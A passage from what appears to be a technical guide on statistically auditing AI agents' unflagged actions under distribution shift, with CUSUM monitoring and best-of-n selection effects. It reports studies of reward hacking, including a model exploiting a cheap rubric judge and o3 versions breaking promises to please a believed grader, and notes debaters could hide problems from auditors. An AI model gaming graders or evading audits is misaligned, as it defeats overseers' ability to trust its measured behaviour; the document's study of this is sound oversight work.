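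Discussion between human experts gives only weak evidence that argument improves judgement. In *TASTE*, strongly confident researchers agreed with researchers outside their pair 59% of the time before discussion and 68% afterwards. This difference could be chance, since there were 76 comparisons before discussion and 65 after. Across all levels of confidence, agreement fell from 53% to 49%.

The debate theorem also assumes ideal players, so it gives no value of s for real ones. An auditor who uses debate as the expensive check still has to run planted cases through the whole procedure, including the debaters, and count how many the judge condemns. The debaters must not be able to tell planted cases from real ones, or they could argue honestly about the planted cases while hiding problems in the real ones.

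## When the system or its inputs change after the check

Suppose the million actions in the running example are one month's work. The auditor's certificate covers that month's 990,000 unflagged actions but none of next month's, which had no chance of being in the sample.

To extend the spot-check's result to new actions, the auditor has to assume that they resemble the old ones. The usual form of this assumption is *exchangeability*, which means that every order in which the cases could have arrived is equally likely. Independent draws from one fixed distribution are exchangeable, and so are cards from a well-shuffled deck.

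Suppose 3,000 checked actions and the next unflagged action are exchangeable. If exactly one of the 3,001 is bad, it is equally likely to be in any position, so the chance that it comes last is 1 in 3,001. The chance of 3,000 clean checks followed by a bad action is therefore at most 1 in 3,001. If all of this month's and next month's unflagged actions are exchangeable, a random sample from this month is also a random sample from both months together, so the 0.1% bound covers both.

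Ordinary changes break this assumption. A new model version may respond differently to the same request. New users may make requests that nobody made before, and the agent may fail in new ways on new tasks. Even if the agent stays the same, a new monitor or alarm threshold changes which actions go unflagged.

*Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) applies conformal prediction to forecasts of electricity use in Australia. The method puts a range around each forecast that should contain the true value 90% of the time if the data are exchangeable. As electricity use drifted, there was a long stretch in which the ranges contained the true value far less than 90% of the time.

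### Reweighting for a known change in inputs

Suppose 80% of this month's unflagged actions were coding and 20% were email, and next month each will make up 50%. The auditor can count each checked email action as 50/20 = 2.5 actions and each checked coding action as 50/80 = 0.625. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) uses the same idea for inputs of any kind, weighting each old case by how much more or less common its input has become.

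Reweighting the old checks works only if the failure rate for each kind of input stays the same. It can therefore handle new users or a new mix of tasks, but not a new model version, which may fail more often on the same inputs. The auditor must also know the new mix, and the old sample must include every kind of task in it. If the agent starts making payments next month, the auditor can't estimate how often the payments go wrong by reweighting checks of coding and email tasks.

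*Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) points out that the standard method also requires the new mix of tasks not to depend on the sample. A manager who gives the agent more email work because all the email checks were clean violates this condition.

Reweighting also loosens the bound. After 3,000 checks that found no bad actions, the worst case is that all the undetected bad actions were email actions. Email's share of actions will grow by a factor of 2.5, so the bound rises from 0.10% to 0.25%. *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) describes this loss of precision as a smaller effective sample size. By the usual rule of thumb, the 3,000 weighted checks are equivalent to about 1,920 unweighted ones.

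### Adding a term for the size of the shift

An auditor who does not know how the population changed, but knows the most it could have changed, can add that maximum to the bound on the miss rate. The change can be measured by *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any one event. "This action is bad" is one such event, so the new miss rate is at most the old one plus the distance. If the distance is at most one percentage point, a bound of 0.1% becomes 1.1%.

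Barber and colleagues give a more flexible version for conformal prediction. The auditor gives each old case i a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, without looking at the data. The guaranteed coverage then falls by at most

(sum of wᵢdᵢ) / (1 + sum of wᵢ),

where dᵢ measures how much the distribution of the whole data set changes if case i and the new case trade places. For independent cases, dᵢ is at most twice the total variation distance between the two cases' distributions.

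For example, suppose 900 cases were checked before an update and 100 after it, and the distance between old and new cases is 20%. With equal weights, a 90% guarantee falls to 54%. If each old case gets a weight of 0.01, the guarantee falls only to about 87%, but the result then depends almost entirely on the 100 new cases.

Unlike reweighting for known inputs, this method allows for changes in how the model behaves, but somebody has to supply the distance. For rare failures, the distance would have to be around 0.1% or less for the method to be useful. Showing that the rate of bad actions has changed by so little takes about as many new checks as issuing a new certificate.

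### Continuing checks with an alarm

The auditor can instead keep checking a random share of new actions and raise an alarm if the failure rate seems to have risen. A standard method is the *CUSUM chart*, a running score that the auditor updates after each check. The auditor divides the probability of the result at the higher failure rate by its probability at the normal rate, adds the logarithm of that ratio to the score, and resets the score to zero if it is negative.

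Suppose the normal miss rate is 0.1% and the auditor wants to notice if it doubles. Doubling makes a bad action twice as likely and a clean one about 0.1% less likely. On a scale where each clean action subtracts 1 point, each bad one adds 692. If the alarm sounds above 3,460 points, six bad actions in quick succession will trigger it, but six spread over 10,000 checks usually will not.

With this threshold, a false alarm occurs about once in 115,000 checks on average. If the miss rate doubles when the score is at zero, the alarm takes about 7,100 checks on average. The number of actions that pass in the meantime depends on the audit rate:

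| Share of unflagged actions checked | Actions between false alarms | Actions before a doubling is noticed | Bad actions among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 38 million | 2.3 million | 4,700 |
| 1% | 12 million | 710,000 | 1,400 |
| 10% | 1.2 million | 71,000 | 140 |

With 3,000 checks a month, as in the running example, the auditor would take more than two months to notice. About half of the 4,700 bad actions would have happened even at the old rate.

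The delay is hard to avoid. *Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023) notes that CUSUM is optimal for a standard formulation of the problem, in which the goal is to minimise the worst-case delay for a given average time between false alarms. Small changes take longer to detect, as *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (2015) also finds. If the miss rate rose tenfold, the same chart would raise an alarm after roughly 600 checks.

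A CUSUM chart that runs forever will eventually raise a false alarm. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) uses confidence sequences to limit the chance of ever raising one. Its test ignores input changes that don't affect the failure rate. It raises an alarm only when a lower bound on the average failure rate since deployment exceeds an upper bound on the original rate by more than a set tolerance.

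*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses prediction-powered inference to add a cheap judge to this test. The guarantee holds however bad the judge is, but each round needs some true labels. The method in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) needs none, but Zhang, Cai and colleagues object that such methods depend on assumptions about the model's calibration that are hard to verify.

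These guarantees limit false alarms but not missed alarms, and an average since deployment can hide a recent change. If the miss rate is 0.1% for ten months and then doubles, the average takes another ten months to reach 0.15%. A team worried about sudden deterioration would do better to use CUSUM or restart the average at each known change.

### Optimising against the cheap signal

Developers also change the population on purpose. A common way to improve a model's answers is *best-of-n* sampling, in which the model writes n answers and a cheap score picks one. Suppose 1% of the answers are bad but get a higher score than any good answer. An auditor checks 3,000 random answers, finds 30 bad and correctly certifies that fewer than 1.4% are bad. If the developer then uses the score to choose the best of 100 answers, the chosen one is bad whenever the 100 include at least one bad answer. The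 probability of that is

1 − 0.99^100 = 63%.

It is 99% for the best of 500. The certificate still holds for the answers the model writes, but users see only the ones the score selects.

None of the remedies above helps much here. The total variation distance between best-of-100 answers and ordinary answers is about 95%, so the bound would guarantee almost nothing after adding it. Reweighting is possible in principle because the selection rule is known, but the 3,000 checks would be only as informative as about 60 direct checks of best-of-100 answers.

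Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, give this example and the general condition behind it. They study systems that sample n answers, discard those a safety filter rejects, and return the highest-scoring one left. The condition is that unsafe answers that pass the filter predominate over safe ones at the very top of the score range. The chance of returning an unsafe answer then approaches 100% as n grows, even if the filter and the score are almost always accurate on average.

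Another test used 714 harmful requests. With one scoring model, the share of unsafe answers rose from 9.1% with a single answer to 13.4% with the best of 256. With another scoring model, and the same answers and filter, it fell to 6.8%. Selection can therefore make outputs safer or less safe, and the filter's error rate does not determine which. A separate model judged which answers were unsafe, so these figures include its mistakes.

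### Evidence from reward models

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) contains the best-known measurements of this problem. A *reward model* predicts which answers people will prefer, and developers train language models to score well on it. Human labels were too expensive for a large study, so the paper used a large reward model in place of true human preferences. Smaller reward models trained on its judgements served as the cheap signal. As optimisation against the cheap signal increased, the large model's score first rose and then fell.

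For best-of-n, the true score followed the curve

true score = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the reward model and d is the square root of the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, a measure of how far selection has moved the outputs from the original distribution. For best-of-n, this divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 3.6 for n = 100. The true score peaks at d = α/2β, and selecting any harder makes the answers worse. More training data for the reward model made this problem less severe.

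According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), the divergence a developer can safely allow grows only with the logarithm of the number of human comparisons used to train the reward model. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 roughly doubles it. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) still finds the rise and fall on school mathematics problems, although a more cautious selection rule avoided it there.

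Training against a cheap judge has similar effects. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical questions, using GPT-4o-mini to judge each answer against a list of criteria. Before training, the judge wrongly credited about 10% of the criteria, according to a majority of three stronger models. Of the criteria for which the model newly gained credit during training, all three stronger models rejected 39% early on and 65% by the end. The judge's score kept rising, while the stronger models' score levelled off.

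With a more accurate judge, the share of rejected credits stayed between 15% and 21%. But a list of criteria can also leave things out. The three stronger models preferred the trained model's answers on 86% of prompts when they used the list, but preferred the original model's answers on 78% without it. The trained model's answers were more complete but longer and less accurate.

A judge's accuracy before training also does not reliably predict how well it will resist exploitation. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) reported that models exploited the more accurate of two judges more often.

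A model may learn to please whatever it believes is grading it. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run without safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. They trained a second copy on documents that reversed the two preferences. They then gave both copies a task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

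The late version broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. In tests of coding style, the tendency to side with the grader over users or developers also generally grew during training. These results come from coding tasks and may not carry over to other work, but they suggest that a model's failure rate could change sharply if it came to believe its graders rewarded something else.

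If audit results feed back into training, the auditor therefore needs to measure the reviewers' sensitivity again afterwards.

### Sampling after selection

The auditor should sample from the outputs that remain after training, filtering and selection are finished. The sample then reflects any effect the optimisation had on the outputs, so the auditor does not need a theory of how it changed them.

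Sampling after selection also takes fewer checks. Suppose a developer uses best-of-100 and wants to certify that fewer than 1% of the selected answers are bad. If the auditor samples the selected answers, 299 clean checks are enough. If the auditor samples before selection, they must allow for the worst case, in which every bad answer gets a top score. They must then show that fewer than about 0.01% of all candidate answers are bad, which takes roughly 30,000 clean checks.

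The auditor should draw a new sample after every change to the model, the monitor, the alarm threshold or the selection rule. But a team that retrains after each failed audit will sometimes pass by luck. To keep the total chance of a false certificate at 5%, however many versions it tests, the team can allow 2.5% for the first version and halve that for each later version. To certify a miss rate below 0.1%, the first version needs about 3,690 clean checks, and each later version needs about 693 more than the one before.

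### The cost of checking again

An obvious objection is that constant rechecking removes the saving that made the cheap signal attractive. That depends on how many actions each version takes before the next change. The table shows the clean checks needed to certify every version's miss rate below 0.1%, with delta at 5% for each, if the agent takes a million actions a month:

| The system changes | Unflagged actions per version | Checks per month | Share of unflagged actions |
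|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 990,000 | about 2,990 | 0.3% |
| Four times a month | 247,500 | about 11,900 | 1.2% |
| Daily | 33,000 | about 86,000 | 8.7% |
| Hourly | 1,375 | about 770,000 | 78% |

At five minutes per check, four certificates a month take about 990 hours of review, compared with 82,500 hours to read every unflagged action. Most of that time is still saved if the system changes daily. The objection holds if it changes hourly, because each version then takes so few actions that the auditor has to read most of them.

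A team that changes its system that often can settle for a weaker claim. A random sample of 3,000 from the whole month's actions still certifies the month's overall miss rate, even if the versions differ. It supports a much weaker claim about any single version. If the system changes daily, all of the 986 misses that a clean sample allows could come from one day's version, which would then have a miss rate of 3%.
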